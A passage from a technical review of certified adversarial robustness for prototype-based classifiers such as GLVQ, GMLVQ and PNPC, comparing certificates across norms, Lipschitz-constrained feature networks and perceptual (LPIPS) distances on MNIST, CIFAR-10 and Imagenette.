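| PNPC | 97.3 | 73.0 | 73.0 (exact) |
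| GLVQ | 95.8 | 67.1 | 67.1 (exact) |
| Globally robust network | 97.0 | 62.8 | 81.9 |
| Orthogonal convolutions | 98.1 | 61.0 | 75.5 |
| Local Lipschitz bounds | 96.3 | 55.8 | 78.2 |
| Convex outer polytopes | 88.1 | 44.5 | 67.9 |

PNPC's 10-point lead is in provable robust accuracy. The first three networks have a higher accuracy under attack than PNPC's exact robust accuracy, so any of them might actually be more robust, but their certificates are too loose to tell. The network with orthogonal convolutions was tested with AutoAttack. The other networks faced weaker attacks, so their upper limits on robust accuracy may be too high.

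Voráček and Hein ran the network with orthogonal convolutions themselves because its designers hadn't reported this test. They tried 20 configurations and took the best certified accuracy after any pass through the data, which favours the network. But the architecture was made for 32-by-32 images, so they padded the MNIST digits with black pixels, which they admit is probably not the best adaptation.

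Randomised smoothing gives probabilistic certificates, so it needs a separate comparison. A smoothed network trained with noise of standard deviation 0.5 has 98.7% clean accuracy and certifies 81.8% of the images at size 1.5, compared with 75.5% for PNPC. It certifies none at size 2, because with the usual 100,000 samples and 99.9% confidence, smoothing can't certify a radius above about 3.8 standard deviations (1.9 here), even if every noisy copy gets the same label. Doubling the noise allows larger radii, but that network does worse than PNPC throughout, with 93.7% on clean images, 62.7% at size 1.5 and 44.9% at size 2.

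In ℓ∞, the prototype models certify much less than the other networks. On MNIST at perturbation size 0.3, GLVQ certifies 80.8%, compared with 93.1% for a network built from units that compute ℓ∞ distances and 93.0% for CROWN-IBP, which combines interval bounds with tighter linear ones during training. At 0.4, PNPC is the better prototype model and certifies 65.6%, compared with 87.4% for CROWN-IBP.

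The gap is also wide on CIFAR-10. For ℓ2 perturbations of size 36/255, the network with local Lipschitz bounds certifies 60.7% and the globally robust network 58.4%, both with a clean accuracy of about 77%. PNPC certifies only 41.9%, even though its certificate is exact. Better certificates can't close this gap, because PNPC's clean accuracy is only 49.2%.

All these network results date from 2022 or earlier. Newer networks can only raise the best certified accuracy, so the prototype models are still at least as far behind on CIFAR-10 and under ℓ∞, unless they have improved too. PNPC may no longer lead on MNIST under ℓ2, since a single network that certifies more than 73.0% at size 1.58 would overtake it.

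## Learned distances and attacks measured in a different norm

Most of the certificates so far measure the perturbation in the classifier's own norm, but an attacker can use a different one. This mismatch matters most for GMLVQ, which learns its distance from the data. A year before the seminorm theorem, Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues (2019) attacked GLVQ, GTLVQ and GMLVQ in *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks*. They found GMLVQ by far the easiest to fool, although all three are trained for a large margin.

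### The 2019 attack study

The study ran nine attacks on the full MNIST test set. Five follow the model's gradient, in a single step or in many small ones. The other four use only the model's output. They include Gaussian blur, salt-and-pepper noise and the Boundary attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves along the decision border towards the original.

For each image and norm, the researchers kept the smallest successful perturbation that any attack found, counting it as zero if the model already misclassified the image. Besides ℓ2 and ℓ∞, they used ℓ0, the number of changed pixels. The table gives the median size of these perturbations and the accuracy (in per cent) that remained at a perturbation size of 1.5 for ℓ2, 0.3 for ℓ∞ and 12 pixels for ℓ0. The number after each LVQ model's name is the number of prototypes per class. The larger versions all have about a million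 parameters.

| Model | Clean | ℓ2 median | ℓ2 accuracy | ℓ∞ median | ℓ∞ accuracy | ℓ0 median | ℓ0 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 99 | 1.5 | 50 | 0.12 | 0 | 19 | 73 |
| Adversarially trained network | 99 | 1.5 | 52 | 0.38 | 93 | 4 | 1 |
| GLVQ, 1 | 83 | 1.5 | 49 | 0.11 | 2 | 22 | 64 |
| GLVQ, 128 | 95 | 2.1 | 68 | 0.19 | 5 | 32 | 79 |
| GMLVQ, 1 | 88 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.03 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
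| GMLVQ, 49 | 93 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.04 | 0 | 6 | 18 |
| GTLVQ, 1 | 95 | 2.1 | 68 | 0.17 | 3 | 34 | 80 |
| GTLVQ, 10 | 97 | 2.2 | 77 | 0.19 | 4 | 35 | 85 |

With one prototype per class, GMLVQ classifies more clean images correctly than GLVQ, but a perturbation a third as large is enough to make it misclassify. Saralajew and colleagues' statement that GMLVQ has the lowest score across all attacks and models is nearly true, but under ℓ0 attacks the adversarially trained network, whose training images had ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.3, does worse than the larger GMLVQ model.

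GMLVQ's low figures are firm evidence of low robustness, but high figures may only mean that the attacks were too weak. Against the adversarially trained network, for example, the gradient attacks needed a median ℓ2 perturbation of at least 4.9, while the Boundary attack needed only 1.5. The later exact computations support the result for GLVQ. The 2020 model with 256 prototypes per class has an exact robust accuracy of 69.7% at perturbation size 1.5, close to the 68% here.

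The paper's conclusion that GTLVQ is on par with the state of the art holds for ℓ2 and ℓ0 but not for ℓ∞. Under ℓ∞ attacks of size 0.3, no LVQ model keeps more than 5% accuracy, while the adversarially trained network keeps 93%.

Adding prototypes helped GLVQ most, raising its accuracy under ℓ2 attack from 49% to 68%. Part of this gain came from higher clean accuracy, but the share of correctly classified images that withstood the attacks also rose, from 59% to 72%. GTLVQ gained less, and GMLVQ hardly changed under ℓ2. Saralajew and colleagues suggest that the images of each digit lie close to a flat surface, which a single GTLVQ subspace already describes well and which GLVQ approximates with many points.

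The successful perturbations also looked different. Many of those for GLVQ and GTLVQ made the image resemble a blend of the original digit and another one. In one case, GTLVQ misclassified a four only after the attack added the closed ring of a nine.

### Why GMLVQ is easy to fool

GMLVQ measures the distance from x to w as ‖Q(x − w)‖, the Euclidean length after multiplication by a learned matrix Q. (The matrix Λ in the error bounds is QᵀQ.) This is a seminorm, so the hypothesis margin is a valid certificate, but for perturbations measured in the same way. The label can't change as long as

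‖Qδ‖ < (d⁻ − d⁺)/2.

To turn this into a Euclidean radius, one needs the largest singular value of Q, written σ, which is the largest factor by which Q stretches any vector. Since ‖Qδ‖ is at most σ‖δ‖, the label is safe for every perturbation with

‖δ‖ < (d⁻ − d⁺)/(2σ).

Suppose two classes differ by only 0.4 in the first feature but hardly vary in it, while they differ by 3 in the second feature and vary widely. The first feature is then the more reliable guide, and training may give it ten times the weight:

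Q = [10 0; 0 1], w⁺ = (0, 0), w⁻ = (0.4, 3).

An input at w⁺ has d⁺ = 0 and, since Q(w⁻ − w⁺) = (4, 3), d⁻ = 5. Its margin in the learned distance is 2.5. Dividing this by σ = 10 gives a certified Euclidean radius of only 0.25. With plain Euclidean distance and the same prototypes, the border would be 1.51 away.

A change to the second feature alone is safe up to at least 2.5, ten times the limit for the first, so the weighting hasn't made the classifier fragile in every direction. For medical measurements, where each feature has its own typical error, these separate limits may be more useful than one Euclidean radius. For an image, the weights don't show which changes a person would notice, and an attacker can put the whole perturbation into the heavily weighted pixels.

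Unequal weights can also improve the certificate. In the running example, with w⁺ = (0, 0), w⁻ = (4, 0) and x = (1, 3), the same Q leaves the border at distance 1. The margin rises to 9.85, and dividing it by 10 gives a radius of 0.99, compared with 0.54 for the unweighted distance. Here Q gives more weight to the first feature, in which the prototypes are far apart, than to the second, which is irrelevant. GMLVQ becomes vulnerable when it relies on features in which the classes differ reliably but only slightly.

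Saralajew and colleagues give a similar explanation. GMLVQ maximises the margin in the space that Q maps to, but a large margin there doesn't imply a large one in the space of images. They add that GMLVQ tends to collapse directions, which helps it generalise but may leave others in which a small change to the image becomes a large one after the mapping. They rescaled Q after every training step so that its squared entries added up to 1. For 784 pixels, σ is then 1/28 if Q treats all directions equally and 1 if it keeps only one, so the divisor can grow by a factor of 28 as Q concentrates on fewer directions.

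GTLVQ also discards directions, but its distance is the Euclidean distance to a subspace, so its margin is a Euclidean radius without any correction.

For GMLVQ, Saralajew and colleagues propose a penalty that pushes Q towards stretching all directions equally. They couldn't train a suitable MNIST model with it because the gradient may be numerically unstable. The penalty would also bring GMLVQ closer to GLVQ, since a Q that stretches all directions equally gives Euclidean distance up to a constant factor. One could instead maximise the Euclidean distance to the border directly, as PNPC does, with Q among the trained parameters.

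### The exact Euclidean distance

Dividing by σ assumes that the attacker's best direction is the one that Q stretches most, which may not be true. For two prototypes, a short derivation gives the exact distance instead. The perturbation reaches the border when

‖Q(x + δ − w⁻)‖² ≤ ‖Q(x + δ − w⁺)‖².

As in the Euclidean case, the quadratic term (here ‖Qδ‖²) cancels, which leaves

2δ·QᵀQ(w⁻ − w⁺) ≥ (d⁻)² − (d⁺)².

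The border is still flat, but it is now perpendicular to QᵀQ(w⁻ − w⁺) and no longer to w⁻ − w⁺. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the shortest perturbation has length

((d⁻)² − (d⁺)²) / (2‖QᵀQ(w⁺ − w⁻)‖).

In the example, QᵀQ(w⁻ − w⁺) = (40, 3), so the exact distance is 25/(2 × 40.1) ≈ 0.31, about a quarter more than the certified 0.25. The exact distance is never below the certificate, because ‖QᵀQ(w⁺ − w⁻)‖ is at most σ‖Q(w⁺ − w⁻)‖, which is at most σ(d⁺ + d⁻).

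With more than two prototypes, one can use this distance for every pair in the min-max bound. The exact problem's constraints also stay linear, so quadratic programs still find the exact radius. This requires all prototypes to share one matrix, because with separate matrices the quadratic terms don't cancel and the borders are curved.

Kaden, Reuss and Villmann (2026), in *Geometric-analytical Generation of Counterfactuals for Prototype-based Classifiers*, use a related formula to explain decisions through counterfactuals, which are nearby inputs that would have received a different label. They find a counterfactual by projecting x onto the border between two prototypes, and measure the distance in the classifier's own norm. For GMLVQ, they first map the data with Q, and the distance in the example is 2.5 in the mapped space. Using the classifier's norm is reasonable for showing what the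 model responds to, but it does not give the smallest change to the original features. The projected point may also fall in the cell of a third prototype, so they check its label afterwards.

### Classifiers with a reject option

If a classifier can reject doubtful inputs, an attacker who wants a wrong label has to cross the decision border and go far enough beyond it for the classifier to accept the input. For this setting, Brinkrolf and Hammer's *Interpretable machine learning with reject option* gives an explicit bound on the smallest change that alters the classification. Saralajew and colleagues note that this bound for GMLVQ depends on training the classifier with reject options, whereas the hypothesis margin does not.

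The triangle inequality shows how much a reject option can add. Suppose the classifier uses Sato and Yamada's rule with squared distances and accepts an input only if μ is below −τ. The nearest prototype of any other class must then be more than κ times as far away as the nearest prototype, where κ = √((1 + τ)/(1 − τ)). A perturbation of learned length r raises d⁺ by at most r and lowers d⁻ by at most r, so an accepted wrong label requires d⁺ + r > κ(d⁻ − r), or

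r > (κd⁻ − d⁺) / (κ + 1).

For τ = 0 this is the hypothesis margin. In the example, a strict threshold of τ = 0.6 gives κ = 2 and raises the bound from 2.5 to 3.33, so the Euclidean radius rises from 0.25 to 0.33.

The exact Euclidean distance grows much more, from 0.31 to about 0.85. Without rejection, the attacker only has to change the first feature, but with rejection that is never enough, because the input stays too far from w⁻ in the second feature. The exact distance has no equally simple formula here because the border of the accepted region is curved.

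But the attacker can more easily get the input rejected. A perturbation of learned length as small as (d⁻ − κd⁺)/(κ + 1), or 1.67 in the example, may be enough. The result also depends on how the classifier measures certainty. *Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers* (Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues, 2022) mentions alternatives such as conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to judge how unusual an input is.

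### Converting a radius between fixed norms

The mismatch also arises when the classifier's norm is fixed. Suppose a certificate guarantees a radius r in the ℓp norm, but the attacker's limit is in the ℓq norm. If q is smaller than p, the radius carries over unchanged, because a vector's ℓq length is never below its ℓp length. If q is larger, Hölder's inequality gives the radius

r / n^(1/p − 1/q),

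where n is the number of features. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, one has to divide the radius by these factors:

| Norm of the certificate | ℓ1 attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 1 | 28 | 784 |
| ℓ2 | 1 | 1 | 28 |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Certifying an image against ℓ∞ attacks of size 0.1 therefore requires a Euclidean hypothesis margin above 2.8. Saralajew and colleagues applied this conversion to their Euclidean GLVQ model in 2020 and could certify only 2.9% of the MNIST test images at this size.

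### The direct formula for Euclidean classifiers

The factor of 28 is a worst case. It applies when the most harmful perturbation changes every pixel by the same amount, and the prototypes determine whether it does. For a classifier with Euclidean distance, one can avoid the conversion by measuring the distance to the border in the attacker's norm from the start. The derivation is the same as for ℓ2 attacks, except that Hölder's inequality takes the place of Cauchy–Schwarz. The exact distance to the border between two prototypes becomes

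((d⁻)² − (d⁺)²) / (2‖w⁺ − w⁻‖\*),

where ‖·‖\* is the dual of the attacker's norm. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞, and ℓ2 is its own dual.

If w⁺ = (0, 0), w⁻ = (3, 4) and x = (1, 0), then (d⁻)² − (d⁺)² = 20 − 1 = 19.

| Attack | Dual norm of (3, 4) | Distance to the border | Best perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 4 | 19/8 ≈ 2.38 | Only the second feature changes |
| ℓ2 | 5 | 19/10 = 1.90 | Both change, in the ratio 3 to 4 |
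| ℓ∞ | 7 | 19/14 ≈ 1.36 | Both change by the same amount |

An ℓ1 attacker puts the whole perturbation into the feature where the prototypes differ most, while an ℓ∞ attacker changes every feature where they differ. If two MNIST prototypes differ by the same amount in 100 pixels and agree in the rest, the ℓ∞ distance to the decision boundary is a tenth of the ℓ2 distance, compared with a twenty-eighth in the worst case for 784 pixels. For GMLVQ with a shared matrix Q, the same argument works with QᵀQ(w⁺ − w⁻) in the denominator.

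For PNPC on MNIST, Voráček and Hein report mean radii of 1.96 for ℓ2, 11.77 for ℓ1 and 0.16 for ℓ∞, all from the same kind of bound. Converting the ℓ2 radius to the other norms would give only 1.96 for ℓ1 and 0.07 for ℓ∞.

The exact radius for a Euclidean classifier under ℓ1 or ℓ∞ attack comes from solving linear programs instead of quadratic ones. On MNIST, this took an average of 0.54 seconds per image for ℓ1 and 1.3 seconds for ℓ∞. The next table compares the accuracies (in per cent) of the 2020 models trained with Euclidean distance under ℓ∞ attack. The converted figures use the hypothesis margin, and dashes mark missing values.

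| Dataset and ℓ∞ size | Model | Certified by conversion | Exact | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | GLVQ | 2.9 | 80.9 | 81.6 |
| | GTLVQ | 0.0 | – | 86.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | GLVQ | 25.5 | 35.2 | 35.6 |
| | GTLVQ | 21.9 | – | 40.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | GLVQ | 4.0 | – | 15.8 |
| | GTLVQ | 0.4 | – | 9.8 |

On MNIST, almost the entire gap between 2.9% and 81.6% was therefore due to the certificate. Part of the gap comes from the conversion and part from the hypothesis margin, which was already loose for Euclidean attacks. The conversion does better on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 because the perturbation is so small that the required Euclidean margin is only 0.43, even though the images have 3,072 values.

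### Which exact radii are feasible to compute

Voráček and Hein worked out the complexity of computing the exact radius for every combination of these three norms, with features between 0 and 1. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time.

| Classifier's distance | ℓ1 attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | NP-hard | NP-hard | Polynomial |
| ℓ2 | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
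| ℓ∞ | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

With ℓ1 distance, even two prototypes are enough to make the problem hard for ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. Voráček and Hein prove this with the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. In their construction, changing a feature doesn't help the attacker until the change is almost complete. Each feature is therefore an item to take or leave, whose weight is the size of the change and whose value is the progress it makes towards the border. In an ℓ∞ attack, changing one feature leaves just as much room to change the others, so the best perturbation moves every feature towards the wrong prototype as far as the limit allows. The same perturbation is best against every right prototype, so the min-max bound is exact.

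With ℓ∞ distance, finding an attack can be hard when the right class has several prototypes. The attacker has to get far enough from each of them, which takes a large difference in only one feature. Choosing which feature to use against each prototype can be as hard as 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of conditions that can each be met in three ways. In the construction that shows this, it is already hard to decide whether any valid input can reach the wrong prototype's region, so the problem is hard whichever norm is used to measure the attack.

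These results don't rule out good certificates. For ℓ∞ distance, the distance to the border between a single pair of prototypes is easy to compute under all three attacks, so the min-max bound is still available. For ℓ1 distance under ℓ1 or ℓ2 attack, this computation is hard even for a single pair, but the hypothesis margin still gives a certificate, after dividing by √n for ℓ2 attack.

### Robustness in three norms at once

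An attacker may also be able to choose the norm. For this case, Voráček and Hein counted an MNIST image as robust only if no perturbation of ℓ1 size 1, ℓ2 size 0.3 or ℓ∞ size 0.1 changed its label. They took these sizes from Croce and Hein, who had trained a neural network to be certifiably robust in several norms. The table gives accuracies in per cent, with a range where only lower and upper limits are known.

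| Classifier | Clean | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNPC | 97.3 | 96.2 | 95.6 | 85.8 | 85.8 |
| GLVQ | 95.8 | 94.2 | 93.2 | 80.9 | 80.9 |
| Neural network | 97.0 | 79.2–93.6 | 89.6–93.8 | 87.6 | 79.2–87.6 |

PNPC has a proven accuracy of 85.8% against all three attacks, compared with 79.2% for the network, even though PNPC's training used only ℓ2. The network might still be more robust, because its true accuracy under these attacks may be as high as 87.6%. At these attack sizes, the combined test mostly measures robustness to ℓ∞ attacks. For both prototype models, the combined figure equals the ℓ∞ figure, so almost every image that fails under ℓ1 or ℓ2 also fails under ℓ∞.

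The order changes on CIFAR-10, where the attack sizes are 2 for ℓ1, 0.1 for ℓ2 and 2/255 for ℓ∞. The network has the highest combined accuracy, between 35.4% and 36.2%, followed by GLVQ at 35.2% and PNPC at 32.7%. GLVQ's combined accuracy is close to the network's, but it classifies only 48.6% of the clean images correctly, compared with 53.0% for the network.

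## Certificates when a neural network supplies the features

Comparing photographs pixel by pixel is too crude, and GLVQ and PNPC both classify only about 49% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Pixel prototypes also take up a lot of memory. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, one prototype per class needs 150 million numbers, compared with 26 million for the widely used network ResNet-50 (Saralajew, Rana and colleagues, 2024, *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations*).

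The usual remedy is to train a neural network φ that turns an image x into a much shorter vector φ(x), called its features or embedding, and to place the prototypes among these vectors. Khan and colleagues reached 79.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a small network that produces 64 features and one prototype per class. But the hypothesis margin then certifies a radius around φ(x), not around x.

### How a network breaks the certificate

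Suppose the input is a single number t and the network produces one feature, which is 0 up to t = 0.5, rises linearly to 1 at t = 0.501, and stays at 1 after that. Class A's prototype is at feature value 0 and class B's is at 1. The input t = 0.5 maps to A's prototype, so its hypothesis margin in feature space is 0.5. This is the largest margin these two prototypes allow, but increasing t by just over 0.0005 still changes the predicted label.

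The certificate is still correct about the features, since the label can't change until the feature has moved by 0.5. But the network stretches small changes near this input by a factor of 1,000, and ordinary training doesn't prevent that. One can restore a useful guarantee by limiting how much the network stretches distances, or by measuring the perturbation as the distance between features.

### The composition theorem

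Two papers from Bielefeld University limit the stretching. The shorter one, a conference paper from April 2026, is by Khalid and Paaßen, in *Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training*, and Khan and colleagues wrote the extended version. Both rest on the same theorem. Suppose that, for a given input x,

- the network satisfies ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for every input y, and
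- the classifier on top gives every point within ε of φ(x) the same label as φ(x).

Then the combined system gives every input within ε/L of x the same label as x.

The theorem holds because any y with ‖x − y‖ ≤ ε/L has φ(y) at most L · ε/L = ε away from φ(x), and the classifier doesn't change the label within that distance. Khalid and Paaßen themselves call the theorem "somewhat trivial". The proof shows that the first condition needs to hold only for inputs y within ε/L of x.

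For a GLVQ classifier with d⁺ and d⁻ measured between features, the label is safe for every perturbation smaller than

(d⁻ − d⁺) / (2L).

If d⁺ = 1, d⁻ = 4 and L = 5, the radius is 0.3. The Euclidean certificate for GMLVQ is the special case where φ multiplies the input by the matrix Q and L is the largest singular value of Q. The theorem works with any valid radius in feature space, including the midplane bound.

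### Why a smaller L is not enough

Reducing L increases the radius only if the margin shrinks by a smaller factor, which requires the network to keep the classes apart while it compresses other differences. Multiplying all features and prototypes by 0.1 leaves the radius and every label unchanged, because L and both distances fall to a tenth. In the example, the distances become 0.1 and 0.4, L becomes 0.5, and the radius is still (0.4 − 0.1)/(2 × 0.5) = 0.3.

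The certified radius also has an upper limit when the prototypes are the features of two images, u⁺ and u⁻. The hypothesis margin is at most half the distance between φ(u⁺) and φ(u⁻), and that distance is at most L‖u⁺ − u⁻‖. The certified radius is the margin divided by L, so it is at most half the pixel distance between the two images, however small L is.

Khan and colleagues note that the margin shrinks along with L, so the radius doesn't simply grow as 1/L. But one reason they give for choosing a small L in their experiments is still that it gives a larger guaranteed radius.

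### Training with sampled neighbours

The Bielefeld papers encourage a small stretch through a penalty during training. For every training image xᵢ, the program creates a neighbour yᵢ by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each input value. In the extended version, the penalty is

Σ max(0, ‖φ(xᵢ) − φ(yᵢ)‖² − L²‖xᵢ − yᵢ‖²),

which is zero if the network stretches none of the sampled pairs by more than L. Training minimises the cross-entropy of an ordinary linear output layer plus λ times this penalty. The penalty takes one extra pass through the network for each batch of images. Adversarial training is much slower because it has to run an attack of several steps on every image.

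In this set-up, the Lipschitz penalty can fall without any change in the predictions if the network divides its features by 10 and the linear layer multiplies its weights by 10. A mild penalty on large weights discourages this, but the value of the Lipschitz penalty alone doesn't show how much robustness the training has produced.

After training, Khan and colleagues froze the network and compared three classifiers, or heads, on top of it: the linear layer, a linear support vector machine (SVM) and GLVQ with one prototype per class. The GLVQ prototypes are images that pass through the network to compute distances, so a person can still look at them. They used each head with networks trained with and without the penalty, giving six models. The datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, which has 9,469 images from ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

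The table gives clean accuracy in per cent, averaged over five splits of the training data. "Lipschitz" marks the networks trained with the penalty, at L = 0.032 and λ = 10.

| Model | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2 | 79.0 | 73.2 |
| SVM | 98.3 | 78.8 | 78.1 |
| GLVQ | 97.8 | 79.2 | 76.4 |
| Lipschitz linear | 98.4 | 76.3 | 65.2 |
| Lipschitz SVM | 98.5 | 76.8 | 68.4 |
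| Lipschitz GLVQ | 98.1 | 76.5 | 67.2 |

Using prototypes reduces accuracy only slightly. The penalty doesn't reduce accuracy on MNIST, but it reduces it by 2 to 3 points on CIFAR-10 and 8 to 10 points on Imagenette. Khan and colleagues attribute the loss on Imagenette to slower training, since all networks got the same 50 passes through the data.

### Robustness under attack

On MNIST, the combination of GLVQ and the penalty is clearly the most robust of the six models. Under projected gradient descent with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.20, it keeps about 53% accuracy, while all three models without the penalty fall to nearly zero. Under the fast gradient sign method, a weaker, single-step attack, its accuracy is about 81% at 0.20 and 43% at 0.40.

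The Carlini–Wagner attack gives a more detailed picture. On MNIST, the mean ℓ2 size of the perturbation it needed to change the label was:

| Head | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and SVM | 0.91 | 1.79 |
| GLVQ | 1.57 | 2.93 |

The penalty nearly doubles the required perturbation for every head, and GLVQ raises it by a further 60 to 70% over the other heads. The two effects appear almost independent on this dataset.

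The benefit largely disappears on photographs. On CIFAR-10, the mean Carlini–Wagner perturbation for GLVQ is 0.194 with and without the penalty. On Imagenette, the penalty raises it from 0.387 to 0.414, but this is less than the variation between runs. The mean for the plain linear model, which the penalty doesn't affect, was 0.36 in one run and 0.46 in another. Under projected gradient descent on Imagenette, the SVM does better than GLVQ when both use the penalty. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the composition theorem doesn't explain such differences between the heads.

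Stronger attacks might lower all these figures. Khan and colleagues started projected gradient descent from only one random point per image and left testing with AutoAttack to future work. They also used the GLVQ loss to attack the GLVQ models and cross-entropy to attack the others, so part of GLVQ's advantage could come from a less effective attack.

Even at face value, the deep model's MNIST result is weaker than that of a shallow prototype model with a suitable norm. The 2020 GLVQ model with ℓ∞ distance has a certified accuracy of 88.5% for perturbations of size 0.2, 35 points above the deep model's accuracy under attack, and its clean accuracy is only about 2 points lower. The network is useful on photographs, where pixel distances fail, but the penalty has improved robustness much less there.

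### Why the penalty certifies nothing

The composition theorem requires a limit that holds in every direction, but the penalty tests only one random direction at a time and discourages violations without preventing them. Khan and colleagues measured how often the trained networks exceeded the target of L = 0.032 on sampled pairs, and how much they stretched those pairs on average.

| Dataset | λ | Pairs over the limit | Mean stretch | Clean accuracy |
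|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 87% | 0.049 | 98.5% |
| | 10 | 25% | 0.028 | 98.3% |
| | 100 | 4% | 0.021 | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 100% | 0.200 | 78.1% |
| | 10 | 95% | 0.081 | 75.5% |
| | 100 | 40% | 0.034 | 67.0% |
| Imagenette | 1 | 98% | 0.103 | 76.4% |
| | 10 | 55% | 0.041 | 66.5% |
| | 100 | 13% | 0.023 | 30.7% |

With λ = 10, the setting used in the main experiments, a quarter of the pairs on MNIST and nearly all pairs on CIFAR-10 break the limit. A larger λ reduces the violations but greatly lowers accuracy on photographs. Khan and colleagues therefore say that ε/L is not a certified radius for their models and that the robustness they report is empirical.

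Testing random directions also greatly underestimates how much the network can stretch a perturbation in the worst direction. A linear map from 784 pixels to 16 features responds to at most 16 independent directions, and random noise lies mostly outside them. Its largest stretch is therefore at least √(784/16) = 7 times its average stretch over random directions. If the MNIST network is roughly linear around each image, an average of 0.028 implies a largest stretch of about 0.2 or more, at least six times the target. A network that met the limit on every sampled pair could still exceed it several times over in the direction an attacker would choose.

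The conference paper used L = 1 and only the fast gradient sign method. Khalid and Paaßen reported that GLVQ with the penalty was consistently the most robust of four models on all three datasets. In the extended version, Khan and colleagues found that a limit L of 0.707 or more leaves the penalty almost inactive, because ordinary training already keeps sampled pairs below it. They also report that in preliminary experiments with L = 1 they mistakenly included the penalty in the loss that the attack was designed to raise, which made the models look much more robust than they were. They don't say whether this affected the conference results, but the conference paper used the same L, so its figures should be treated with caution.

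### Networks with a built-in limit

A valid certificate requires an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant L that holds for every input. Computing L exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, but an upper bound is easy to find, because a network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. For example, three layers with constants 2, 3 and 0.5 give L ≤ 3. This bound is often far above the true value, because the next layer may shrink the direction that one layer stretches most.

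Designers can avoid most of this looseness by building the network from layers that preserve length. Multiplying a vector by an orthogonal matrix doesn't change its length, so such a layer has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. The ReLU activation also has a constant of 1. A network built only from these parts has L ≤ 1 however it is trained, and the hypothesis margin of a GLVQ head on top of it would be a valid Euclidean radius for the input, without sampling or correction.

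Networks with orthogonal convolutions follow this design, though the ones Voráček and Hein compared with PNPC on MNIST compute ordinary class scores instead of distances to prototypes. If L ≤ 1, a perturbation of length r changes the difference between two scores by at most √2 · r, so the gap between the two highest scores, divided by √2, is a certified radius. For ℓ2 perturbations of size 1.58, Voráček and Hein's configurations had certified accuracies from 57.2% to 61.0%, and networks with two older kinds of orthogonal convolution had 56.4% and 54%.

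These results don't show how well a prototype head would do on the same networks. The formula implies that training would have to make d⁻ − d⁺ large in a feature space that the network can't enlarge. A loss on this unnormalised difference would optimise it more directly than the GLVQ cost does.

### Measuring the perturbation with the network

Voráček and Hein instead measured perturbations in feature space. The distance ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ obeys the triangle inequality for any network φ, so the hypothesis margin is a valid radius under this distance. If the distance reflects how different two images look to people, the radius is useful even without a limit on L.

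They used LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which compares the internal activity of a fixed network, in this case the image classifier AlexNet. At each position in a layer, the network computes a list of numbers, one per channel. LPIPS scales every such list to length 1, which removes differences in overall strength. For a layer with height H and width W, it then divides the list by √(HW), so that large layers don't dominate. Joining all the lists gives one long vector φ(x), and the unweighted LPIPS distance is simply

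d(x, y) = ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖.

(The original version also multiplies the channels by weights fitted to human judgements.) This distance is Euclidean in feature space, so PNPC can place its prototypes there and use the midplane bound.

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) provides some of the evidence that LPIPS tracks human perception. Participants saw an image and an attacked copy for one second each and said whether the two were the same. Across attacks of various types and strengths, the average LPIPS distance correlated at 0.94 with the share of pairs that participants called different.

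### Using the sphere constraints

The midplane bound allows φ(x) to move anywhere in feature space, but most points there don't correspond to any image. After the scaling, the channel values at each position in a layer form a vector of length 1/√(HW), so the vector lies on a sphere. In AlexNet the values are also never negative. Voráček and Hein required the perturbed point to satisfy both constraints, as they had done with the pixel range.

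An example with a single list of two values shows why this helps. Features must lie on the circle of radius 1 and have no negative values, but prototypes don't have to lie on the circle. The features of x and the right prototype are both at (1, 0), and the wrong prototype is at (0.6, 0). The midplane between the prototypes is the vertical line through (0.8, 0), which is only 0.2 away from the features of x. But (0.8, 0) isn't on the circle. The only allowed point on the line is (0.8, 0.6), at distance 0.63, so the constraints more than triple the radius.

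With many spheres, the exact minimum is hard to compute because the constraint that a list has a fixed length isn't convex. As with the quadratic programs, however, every value of the dual problem is a valid lower bound. Let z be the features of x, split into lists z_s of length r_s, and let v = w⁻ − w⁺ and b = (‖w⁺‖² − ‖w⁻‖²)/2. With m layers, the bound is

√( 2m − 2 min over λ ≥ 0 of ( Σ_s r_s ‖(z_s + λv_s)⁺‖ + λb ) ),

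where the superscript plus on the brackets sets negative entries to zero. The program has to search over only one number, λ, which is fast. In the example, the best λ is 2.5 and the bound is √(2 − 1.6) = 0.63, the exact distance. (The published formula has the opposite sign in front of λ. Taken literally, it would give a radius of zero for every correctly classified image.)

### Results for the perceptual distance

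On CIFAR-10, the perceptual PNPC has a clean accuracy of 80.3%, 31 points higher than PNPC on pixels, and a certified accuracy of 40.5%. Voráček and Hein don't state the radius for the certified accuracy in their text, but it is presumably an LPIPS distance of 0.5, because they compare the figure with a result that Laidlaw et al. measured at that distance.

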